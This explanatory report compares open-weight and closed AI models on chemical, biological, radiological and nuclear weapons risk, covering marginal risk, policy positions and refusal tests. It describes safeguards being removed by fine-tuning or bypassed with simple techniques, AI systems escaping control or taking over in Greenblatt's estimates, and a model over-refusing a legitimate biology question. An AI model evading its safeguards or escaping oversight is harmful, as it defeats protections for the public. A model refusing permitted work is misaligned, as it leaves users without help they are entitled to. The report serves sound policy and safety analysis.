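# Open-Weight AI Models and Weapons Information: How the Risk Compares with Closed Models

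## What open-weight models are and what counts as weapons information

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough computing power can run and change it. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a licensed host, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. This report mostly concerns large language models, which take in text and often images and produce text. They can answer questions across most of science, including the parts relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

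*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added protections to new closed models after testing could not rule out that the models might help a novice make a biological weapon. Many of those protections operate outside the model and depend on the company controlling access to it. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. How much this loss of control adds to the danger depends on what information the models can provide, what people can do with it, and what was already available to them.

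### Weights, downloads and fine-tuning

A language model starts out as a very large set of more or less random numbers, called weights. In training, a program feeds the model text, compares its predictions of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. After a very large number of adjustments, the weights hold what the model has learned about language, chemistry, cookery and everything else in the text. This knowledge is spread across the weights, so nobody can remove a subject by deleting one section of the file.

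Publishing a model mostly means putting this file on a public site. When Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, put its Kimi K3.1 Pro on the hosting site Hugging Face in November 2026, the file held 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, that is 1.4 terabytes, and running the model takes far more than a home computer. Anyone on a modest budget who self-hosts (runs a model on machines they own or rent) therefore gives up some capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the loss at ten points on a common capability index for a user with a single server and 23 points for a user with a single graphics chip. The best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by only three points on that index.

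Fine-tuning is further training on selected data. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a university might fine-tune one to handle a language with few speakers, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. People who hold the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Users can weaken safeguards by accident too. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites research in which well-meaning users did this while adapting a model for another purpose.

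Release is also permanent. A hosting site can take a file down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. A developer who discovers a flaw also cannot make people install the corrected version.

### Open source, open weights and closed access

Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the formal definition of open-source AI and found that none supplied the information about training data that the definition requires.

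The weights matter most for weapons risk because a person can run and retrain a model without seeing its training data. Without that data, however, outsiders cannot directly check a company's claim that it left hazardous material out of training.

Licences also vary, and some permit nearly any use. Others, Lambert notes, require large businesses to get a separate agreement or include an acceptable use policy, and courts have yet to test many of these terms. A use policy may deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does not stop someone who is already planning a crime from running the model on their own computer.

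Closed models offer different levels of access. Some are available only inside an app, while others accept requests from customers' software, and a few developers let customers fine-tune a model that never leaves the developer's machines. In each case the developer can see requests, refuse customers or switch the model off. Customers can also use open-weight models through hosted services. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking by an independent testing firm, lists 18 services that run Kimi K3.1 Pro for customers. Those services can filter and monitor requests as a closed developer does, but a customer who dislikes the filters can download the weights instead.

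The leading models change every few months. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put open-weight models about three months behind closed ones at that time. The best American open-weight model was Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier (Amazon, 2026). Google's recent closed models include Gemini 4 Neon (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

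| Access | Maker | Leading models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Closed | OpenAI (US) | GPT-6 Astra family |
| Closed | Google (US) | Gemini 4 family |
| Open-weight | Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Open-weight | Tencent (China) | Hy4 |
| Open-weight | DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Open-weight | Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 |
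| Open-weight | Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8 |
| Open-weight | Amazon (US) | Ergo |
| Open-weight | Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open |
| Open-weight | Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4 |

### Four classes of weapon

The label CBRN covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which have little in common technically. In *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*, written for a nonproliferation research centre, Stewart (2024) doubted that one scheme could cover them all and called for a separate examination of each technology. For each class, it helps to ask how much the need for information, materials, skill and equipment limits someone trying to make a weapon.

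The general physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades. The main obstacles are getting fissile material and completing a long chain of industrial stages, from mining to manufacture, each with its own engineering know-how. A better-informed individual would still be far from having any of these. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, requires much less science, so the main obstacles are getting material that regulators license and track, and surviving the handling of it. Because information was never scarce for radiological weapons, a model that supplies more of it changes little.

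Chemical weapons fall in between. Much of the chemistry is published, but an international treaty and export controls restrict key ingredients, and larger quantities require more skill and equipment. Among the weapons AI might help people make, biological weapons worry specialists most. Living agents reproduce, so getting enough material is less of an obstacle, and expertise and laboratory practice are a larger part of the difficulty. A language model supplies information and perhaps some of the skill, so it is relevant to a larger share of the obstacles in biology than in nuclear engineering. Even in biology and chemistry, some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures would still stop most novices.

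Testing is similarly uneven. OpenAI's risk framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, covers biological and chemical capabilities, whereas Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's include all four classes. A finding about "CBRN risk" may therefore rest almost entirely on biology, so it helps to check which classes were tested.

### Recall, search and coaching

"Weapons information" is a loose term. It covers history and general science found in any good library, technical detail scattered across specialist papers, and the practical judgement that experts acquire through lab work and rarely write down, which the literature calls tacit knowledge. Much of it is also dual-use, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask the same question and need the same answer. Stewart proposes asking whether a model's output adds something new or only repackages what a person could find online, and whether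 the model can pass on tacit knowledge. The answers depend a good deal on how the person is using the model.

In the simplest case, the model answers from its weights without internet access, so it can offer only what it learned in training. It may also be wrong, and a novice would have trouble noticing.

Many models can now also use a search engine. Software around the model sends the queries and returns the results, and the model picks out what is relevant and combines it. The combination can be useful even if every source is public, because finding scattered pieces and judging which of them fit together takes expertise. Bengio and colleagues conclude that models let novices find and understand such information faster than internet searches alone would. A self-hosted model with a search tool can also look up what its training left out, so its usefulness depends less on its weights.

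Coaching goes on over days or weeks. A person tries something, reports what went wrong, perhaps with a photograph or a data file, and asks what to do next. In February 2024, when models could diagnose text logs and not much else, Stewart called this technical assistance. He ranked it as more serious than brainstorming a plan, which he thought would usually add little to books and the web. Models can now troubleshoot from images and video too. Coaching is the use in which a model might supply some tacit knowledge. Tests made up of single questions do not measure it, and it is the hardest use to test because the result depends on the person as much as on the model.

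### What a model can say and what it will say

A model's capability is the best answer it could produce, and its willingness is what it does produce when asked, given its training and safeguards. Willingness here describes only behaviour and doesn't imply that the model has wishes. One model might refuse every question about weapons even though its weights hold a great deal of relevant knowledge, while another might answer every question but contain little such knowledge. The second would score worse on a test that counts refusals, but the first would be more useful to anyone able to remove its refusals.

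Developers can try to reduce a model's willingness to help or its capability. Refusal training lowers willingness and leaves most of the knowledge in place. Data filtering is meant to lower capability by leaving hazardous material out of the training text. A recent example comes from another field, computer hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from training before it published the model's weights. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without this filtering solved 90.5% of tasks, and the published version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. So the filtering lowered capability, but by much less than the rest of the training had raised it.

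Refusal training and data filtering are model-level safeguards, built into the weights and published with them. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and account bans. A filter is usually a second, smaller model. Stewart described an early version at OpenAI, in which ChatGPT would begin an answer and then delete it once the filter flagged the text.

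The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filters and bans need control over access, so no developer can apply them to every copy of a model whose weights are published. Refusal training stays in the weights, but a user who has them can often reverse it easily. Some developers publish a filter alongside the model, but the person running the model decides whether to switch it on. The risk from a closed model therefore depends on the model's capability, its willingness to help, and how well the surrounding system works. When a skilled and determined user has an open-weight model, the risk depends mostly on the model's capability. Many users are neither skilled nor determined, and a refusal may well stop them.

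### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists uplift studies among its priorities for biological and chemical security. Suppose that 12 of 50 people succeed at a laboratory task with internet access, while 18 of another 50 succeed with internet access and a model (these numbers and all those that follow are invented). The success rate rises from 24% to 36%, an uplift of 12 percentage points. If the first group had also used last year's model, the gap might have been smaller, so an uplift figure means little unless readers know what the comparison group used.

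Marginal risk applies the same kind of comparison to the world at large. It is the risk that a release adds to what other models and public sources already create:

**Marginal risk = P(harm with the release) − P(harm without the release)**

Suppose 20 groups a year attempt one kind of attack, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding if nobody releases a capable model. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is then about 2%. The table shows how this yearly chance changes as models raise each group's chance of success.

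| Invented situation | Each group's chance of success | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No capable model available | 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% |
| New model offered only as a closed service with safeguards | 1.1 in 1,000 | 2.2% |
| Older, nearly equal open-weight model already public | 1.45 in 1,000 | 2.9% |
| New model's weights published | 1.5 in 1,000 | 3.0% |

Publishing the weights adds one percentage point compared with having no capable model. It adds 0.8 points compared with offering the same model as a closed service, which is the most important comparison between open and closed release. If a nearly equal open-weight model is already available, publishing the new one adds only 0.1 points. People sometimes disagree about a release only because they are using different baselines.

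The number of groups matters as much as the uplift. With two groups a year instead of 20, the same model would raise the yearly chance only from about 0.2% to 0.3%. A release might also lead groups to try who otherwise never would have, an effect that no laboratory study of uplift would detect.

Bengio and colleagues point out that judging releases one at a time can miss how small increases in risk add up. Ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points would raise the yearly chance from 2% to 3%, though each may have looked negligible compared with the one before. Marginal risk can also be negative, if a model helps defenders more than attackers. Nobody can observe what happens both with and without a release, so any estimate depends on assumptions about who would attempt an attack and what else they could have used.

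## Three views on publishing the weights of capable models

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. The letter was prompted by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost, according to Axios (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. OpenAI and Google added their names within days, but Anthropic did not sign.

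Hardly anyone argues outright for banning open weights. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, asked who was leading the campaign for a ban and answered, "Nobody's admitted to it." People disagree about when a model becomes too dangerous to publish and who has to prove it. Some would withhold weights past a certain level of danger, some would publish widely and rely on other defences, and some would decide case by case after testing each model. Most of the 2026 debate was about hacking, and parts of it don't apply well to CBRN weapons.

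### Withholding weights past a level of danger

The case for withholding weights starts from the fact that a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after publishing it, but can still publish a harmless one it held back. AISI calls the result of publishing a dangerous model "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Nobody knows everything a model can do at release, and if someone later discovers a dangerous use of a closed model, the company can still add a filter.

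The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was early to put forward this view. In a report quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Centre's researchers accepted that open-sourcing had brought large benefits for most software, but thought the risks of open-sourcing some highly capable models in the near future might be "sufficiently extreme" to outweigh the benefits. Elizabeth Seger, the report's lead author, now also makes one of the better-known arguments for openness.

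Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the open letter in a company statement on 27 July 2026. He wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He worries most about biology. He thinks a sufficiently capable model might let attackers prepare a pandemic quickly, whereas defending a population takes years even when things go well, as the American crash programme for COVID vaccines showed. The letter's signatories assume that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

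He nevertheless rejects a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists, who are unlikely to be covered by such a rule. He wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Alexander found the statement ambiguous. He pointed out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so an endorsement limited to harmless models may soon exclude the best ones.

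One objection to withholding a model is that it achieves little if a competitor publishes its equal a few months later. Supporters of withholding answer that those months are useful. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and it describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic used such a gap in April 2026, when it gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

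That head start has ended, according to the same report. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August, has comparable hacking skills, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concede that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

A delay of a few months helps much less against a biological weapon than against a software flaw. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can vaccinate the world against an unknown disease in four to seven months. The biological case for withholding weights therefore depends on whether developers everywhere could keep withholding them for years. Amodei likewise says that testing under his own proposal would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation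 on biological weapons is possible because China has the same interest in preventing them.

### Publishing widely

The main argument for wide release, with respect to CBRN weapons, is that attackers lack skills and physical resources far more than they lack written information. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists tacit expertise, laboratory access, materials and equipment among the hard constraints. The essay acknowledges that biosecurity researchers worry about models that help someone find and combine technical information, and about weights that spread irreversibly. It argues that these worries don't justify treating open models as a CBRN threat, because even a would-be attacker who was taught very well by a model would still lack a laboratory.

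Another argument is that the information is already public. An early paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that language models could help people find out about biological weapons, but, as Stanford HAI noted, it didn't compare the models with the internet. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison, and neither found that people with a model did significantly better than people with the internet alone. Researchers who reviewed the evidence after a workshop run with Stanford found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or tools without AI did (Princeton Engineering, 2024). These results come from models several generations behind the current ones, and a study with few participants can easily miss a real difference. The argument from materials and laboratory skill holds up better because it doesn't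 depend on the models being weak.

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that openness also helps defenders. Its signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they say that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside teams will find more faults in a model than its developer would. The same month, staff at the hosting site Hugging Face tried to analyse a hack of the site by OpenAI's agents, but their questions set off the security filters of closed models. They used an open model instead, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* had already argued that open models give defenders capabilities that a few rich organisations would otherwise keep to themselves.

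Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Most of these advantages come from owning the system under attack and have no close counterpart in biology. Filters can obstruct biologists too, though. Alexander complained about how quickly Claude Fable stopped helping when he asked it a biology question (it has since handled such questions a little more gracefully), and a vaccine researcher might have the same experience. Some safety research, including work by one of AISI's teams, also requires access to the weights.

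Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, went further in an October 2026 post, "The cyber risk discourse is broken". When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, prominent commentators had warned of disaster if criminals got hold of it. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3, whose weights were published, had since crossed the same threshold, and that more than a month later there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He wrote that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, there would have been more security incidents but the world would have been "more or less fine". In his view, people who warned about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction, which he expected to prove wrong.

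A wave of critical software flaws, which some people called Black October, then came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his earlier post but said he was nervous. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry handles software, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still held that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI, a research group, had used GLM-5.3 to find a serious flaw in the Firefox browser, but an attacker would still have had to get victims to visit a malicious website.

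Lambert's several-step reasoning resembles the Wilson Center's point about laboratories. His test of waiting to see what happens works much less well for CBRN weapons. A quiet month is informative about hacking because attempts happen every day, but attempts to build a biological weapon are rare. In the invented example earlier, a year passes without a successful attack 98% of the time if no capable model exists and 97% of the time if someone publishes one, so even a long quiet period would hardly help to distinguish the two cases.

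#### Concentration of power

Many supporters of open weights see weapons as a side issue and worry more about the most capable models staying closed permanently. A few companies would decide who may use them, at what price and for which purposes, and could change or withdraw a model that a hospital or ministry relied on. Governments could also put pressure on those companies. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, mention that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from Anthropic's most advanced models. A foreign company that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it.

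Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good, according to Newsroom America. Her earlier work shows that a person can hold this view and still think some models are too dangerous to publish. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* covers how open weights are used in safety research and when their harms might exceed their benefits. On the political side, Alexander says that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

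Some also make the argument on security grounds. The letter's signatories point out that a society relying on a few closed models has a few single points of failure, and that outsiders may be unable to detect a fault in any of them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the preoccupation with keeping bad actors out gives more power to a few Silicon Valley companies while governments neglect to strengthen the systems under attack. Lawfare's Tom Uren thinks governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos on a desk at home, because keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

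Open weights spread power less than people often claim. People with the right hardware can download a model, use it and adapt it, but most cannot train its successor, and the companies that publish the best open models could stop at any time. Amodei also fears concentrated power, but his greatest concern is an authoritarian government that builds the strongest models, perhaps in secret. He considers open weights irrelevant to that danger.

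The argument about power gives people a reason to accept a somewhat higher chance of a CBRN attack, but it doesn't lower anyone's estimate of that chance. Two people could agree on every figure about weapons and still disagree about release because one of them is more afraid of a world run by four companies.

### Letting tests decide

*Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes opening models in tiers, in proportion to how safe their developers have shown them to be. The Centre wants decisions about each model to rest on evidence rather than "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure". One reason is that "open-weight" is too broad a category for a single rule. Among the ten most-downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

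A second reason is that developers now set their own rules. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high CBRN risk. DeepSeek published an updated version of R1, which in July outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. These benchmarks do not test weapons knowledge, as CFG acknowledges, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Still, one company's caution does little to protect people if another publishes an equivalent model. CFG wants government institutes to set shared risk thresholds and test methods, and suggests borrowing the "safety case", a structured argument that links precise safety claims to evidence.

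OpenAI is the best-known example of a developer that tested before release. It announced an open-weight model in 2025, promised to test it under its own risk framework, and then delayed it, citing safety. It published the model, gpt-oss, that August. Before the release, its researchers trained a version for misuse to see how dangerous it could become, and compared it with OpenAI's own danger threshold and with open models already available. OpenAI's stated reasons for releasing the model were consistent with the open letter. In a statement quoted by Awesome Capital (2025), the company said that open models lower barriers for emerging markets and small organisations, and that American ones help to spread "democratic AI rails".

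Safety thresholds and marginal-risk tests can give opposite answers. Suppose a new model could seriously help a novice make a weapon, but an almost equal model has been public for two months. A marginal-risk test would probably let the developer publish because the release adds little risk, while a rule requiring demonstrated safety would not. But under a marginal-risk test, many small increases in risk add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. A safety rule may stop a careful developer from publishing while people go on using a careless developer's model.

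People who favour testing also disagree about who carries the burden of proof. CFG places it on developers, who should open a model only if they have credible evidence that its risks can be managed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that regulators should restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and a less burdensome measure would not deal with it. When the risk is uncertain, as it usually is, CFG's rule would keep the weights private, while the other would allow their release.

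Many experts recommend staged release as a compromise, according to MIT Technology Review. The developer first offers the model as a closed service, then widens access as confidence in its safety grows. Z.ai did a brief version of this with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is a short time to find out what a new model can do, and Anthropic complained about the model afterwards.

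Amodei's call for mandatory tests puts him close to this group. His critics think such tests would become a bottleneck. The investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, complained that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. A harder problem is that a test can miss an ability that somebody later draws out of the model, though the developer can still address it after release if the model is closed.

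### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths and benefits

Few people in this debate quantify both the risks and the benefits of publishing weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did so in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He considered models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education make CBRN weapons, especially biological ones, and compared publishing such models with keeping them closed behind good safeguards.

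| Quantity | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Added chance of a pandemic about as lethal as COVID | Somewhat more than 0.1% a year |
| Expected deaths from publishing such models | About 100,000 a year |
| Cost, at $1 million to $10 million per life | $100 billion to $1 trillion a year |
| Chance that AI systems take over from humans | About 30% |
| Expected deaths from AI takeover and other sources | Perhaps 20% of people |

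The figure of 100,000 deaths a year is an average. In most years nobody would die, but in a rare year tens of millions might. Greenblatt puts COVID's toll at around 30 million, so an added chance of exactly 0.1% a year would give 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 from COVID-sized pandemics alone would take an added chance of about 0.33%. Greenblatt's estimate is "somewhat more" than 0.1%, which explains part of the gap. The possibility of worse pandemics may explain the rest, since he stresses that the harm is heavy-tailed (a few extreme cases account for most of the total).

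Greenblatt acknowledges how uncertain his figure is. It depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent people want to attempt such an attack, and that number could jump if an early incident drew a lot of publicity. He says experts have made similar estimates, but the formal models he knew of were unpublished. According to a commenter on the post, epidemics and pandemics from 1900 to 2023 imply about 2.36 million expected deaths a year at today's population, so Greenblatt's figure would raise the total by roughly 4%.

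He thinks publishing would do more harm than good on these numbers alone. To make up for the deaths, open weights would have to bring ordinary economic benefits worth 0.1% to 1% of GDP more than the same model offered as a closed service, and he doubts that they do.

Greenblatt changes his mind because he worries most about future AI systems that could do all human intellectual work and might escape human control. He thinks open weights reduce that risk, because researchers outside the big companies can retrain the models and study their inner workings, and because the public sees what AI can do. Open weights might also speed up the development of dangerous systems, which he counts as a drawback. He doesn't estimate how much they reduce the risk overall, but by his other figures a very small reduction would be enough. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths.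 If a year of open release lowered that by one part in 16,000, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused.

The conclusion therefore depends on the 30% and the 20%. If the expected deaths from later AI risks were a thousand times lower, at 0.02% of people, open weights would have to cut them by about 6% to break even, which is a large effect to expect from some extra research and publicity. Greenblatt says the trade would probably not be worth it if he expected governments and companies to handle the later risks reasonably well. The benefits of open weights would also shrink if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

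His practical advice is more cautious than his arithmetic. He calls open release at this level "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and won't campaign for it. He also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against it. He thinks publishing would still be a "unilateral and aggressive" act for a company unless a legitimate and impartial body had made the decision. He stops supporting open release once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or can copy themselves and survive without help. He thinks open weights are probably also bad once models can greatly speed up research into new biological weapons.

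He also suggests ways to reduce the risk. He guesses that leaving hazardous virology out of training might cut it by a factor of two or three, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk from models at this level of ability. In 2025 his question mostly concerned future releases, since the models he suspected of being near the threshold were closed. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and developers have published several more capable than any he was writing about.

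Alexander also declines to campaign for a ban, but for a different reason: he expects a warning before any large attack. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that the first small AI-assisted attack would push governments into drastic action. The median death toll of non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events is zero. However, Greenblatt's estimate comes almost entirely from rare, extreme attacks, which a median doesn't measure. Alexander himself raises the best objection to his argument, which is that attempts are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no small attack before a large one.

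### Commercial interests

Both sides include companies that would profit if their view prevailed. In *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an analysis for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 吕 (2026) reviewed the letter's signatories. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains whenever an organisation runs its own model. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder but also rents out computing power for open models, which keeps it from depending on one supplier. Meta's free models undercut its rivals' subscriptions. The investment firms that signed the letter fund start-ups that could never afford to train a large model.

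Closed developers have at least as much at stake. When the letter appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public at valuations approaching $1 trillion that depended on customers continuing to pay for closed models. Kahn said Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur quoted by CSET, had accused companies that would rather not compete with open source of talking up the dangers to get governments to require licences. Amodei denies any such motive.

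Interests do not predict positions on open weights very well. 吕 read OpenAI's absence from the letter as a defence of its paid business, but OpenAI signed within days. Three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi thinks self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow (*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, 2026).

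When a company reports on a rival's model or its own, its motive is a reason to look for a second source, though it doesn't make the claim false. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is such a source for GLM-5.3. It tested the model before Anthropic's report came out and judged it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. But for many claims about CBRN risk, outsiders have only the developer's own tests.

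### The factual questions in dispute

Some of the disagreement concerns values, such as how to weigh deaths from an attack against freedom from a few powerful companies. Much of it turns on facts that researchers can at least partly measure:

1. **Will open models answer?** If published models reliably refused weapons requests, even after someone had retrained them, withholding them would gain little. If they answer readily, casual users get help as well as determined ones.
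2. **How good is the answer?** The claim that everything is already public implies that a model adds only convenience. It would fail if models could supply correct, specialised guidance that is hard to find or piece together, with or without a search engine.
3. **Does the answer help a person?** The Wilson Center's argument needs laboratory skill and materials to remain obstacles even for someone with a patient and knowledgeable coach. Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths require a model that gets some amateurs past them.
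4. **Does closed access protect?** Greenblatt assumes that safeguards on closed models remove most of the risk. Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models because of the monitoring, whereas the letter's signatories stress that closed models can be breached and misused. If closed safeguards leak badly, publishing the weights costs less than it seems to.
5. **Can developers make published weights safe?** A model that never learned the hazardous material, and that an attacker could not easily teach, would give people most of the benefits of openness at a much lower risk. Greenblatt expects filtering to help but not to solve the problem, because an attacker could train the model on the missing material.

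## How often open and closed models refuse weapons requests

Results published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether open-weight models refuse weapons requests less often than closed ones. A test of 27 models found no clear difference in refusals between the two groups. A US government test found that Chinese open-weight models answered many more sensitive biology questions than closed American models did, and a safety nonprofit reported that one of those Chinese models refused nothing. Differences in what each tester asked and which safeguards were running at the time explain most of the conflict.

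### How a refusal test works

A tester writes a set of requests, sends each one to the model, and has a grader score the replies. The choice of requests largely decides the result. Some sets contain requests that state a plan to hurt people, while others contain technical questions that a vaccine researcher might routinely ask. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades models against the risks named in the EU's code of practice for AI. It uses SOSBench, a set of requests for CBRN help specific enough to be of practical use.

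The grader is usually another language model, because people would need weeks to read thousands of replies. The simplest graders mark each reply as either a refusal or an answer. This works badly when a model warns that the request is dangerous and then answers it anyway, which is common. A scale works better, such as the one *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* uses for hacking requests, which runs from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code.

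Some testers also score detail. They list in advance the terms that a useful reply to each question would contain, and the grader reports what percentage of them appear. A model that agrees to help but gives a vague answer scores high on compliance and low on detail.

A model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score on a test of only dangerous requests, but it would be useless to a hospital. Careful testers therefore also check for false refusals, which helps them tell whether a high refusal rate comes from good judgement or blanket caution. The EU-oriented dashboard does this for computer security, with a separate set of legitimate questions that a model should answer.

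The main weakness of refusal tests is that they don't measure accuracy. A long, detailed answer can contain mistakes that would cause anyone who followed it to fail. Suppose model A refuses 90 of 100 requests and answers the other ten correctly, while model B refuses only 40 and gets nearly all of its 60 answers wrong (these numbers are invented). Model A has given more real help, even though model B looks much worse on a refusal test. Checking accuracy requires specialists, and an answer key for weapons questions would itself be hazardous.

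A refusal rate therefore needs to be read alongside other evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to judge misuse: automated tests, expert red-teaming (specialists try to get harmful help from a model) and trials with human participants. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposes combining safety benchmarks with capability thresholds, and says the benchmarks are still in development.

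### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The most detailed public comparison of refusals is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 three weeks earlier, and it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI compared its safeguards with those of two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and four closed American models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5). All of these developers have since released newer models, so the results describe the middle of 2026.

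For biology, CAISI used a private set of sensitive questions. AI graders recorded how often each model fully complied, and a keyword check measured how much relevant detail the replies contained. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI says the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so the result does not show whether the answers were correct.

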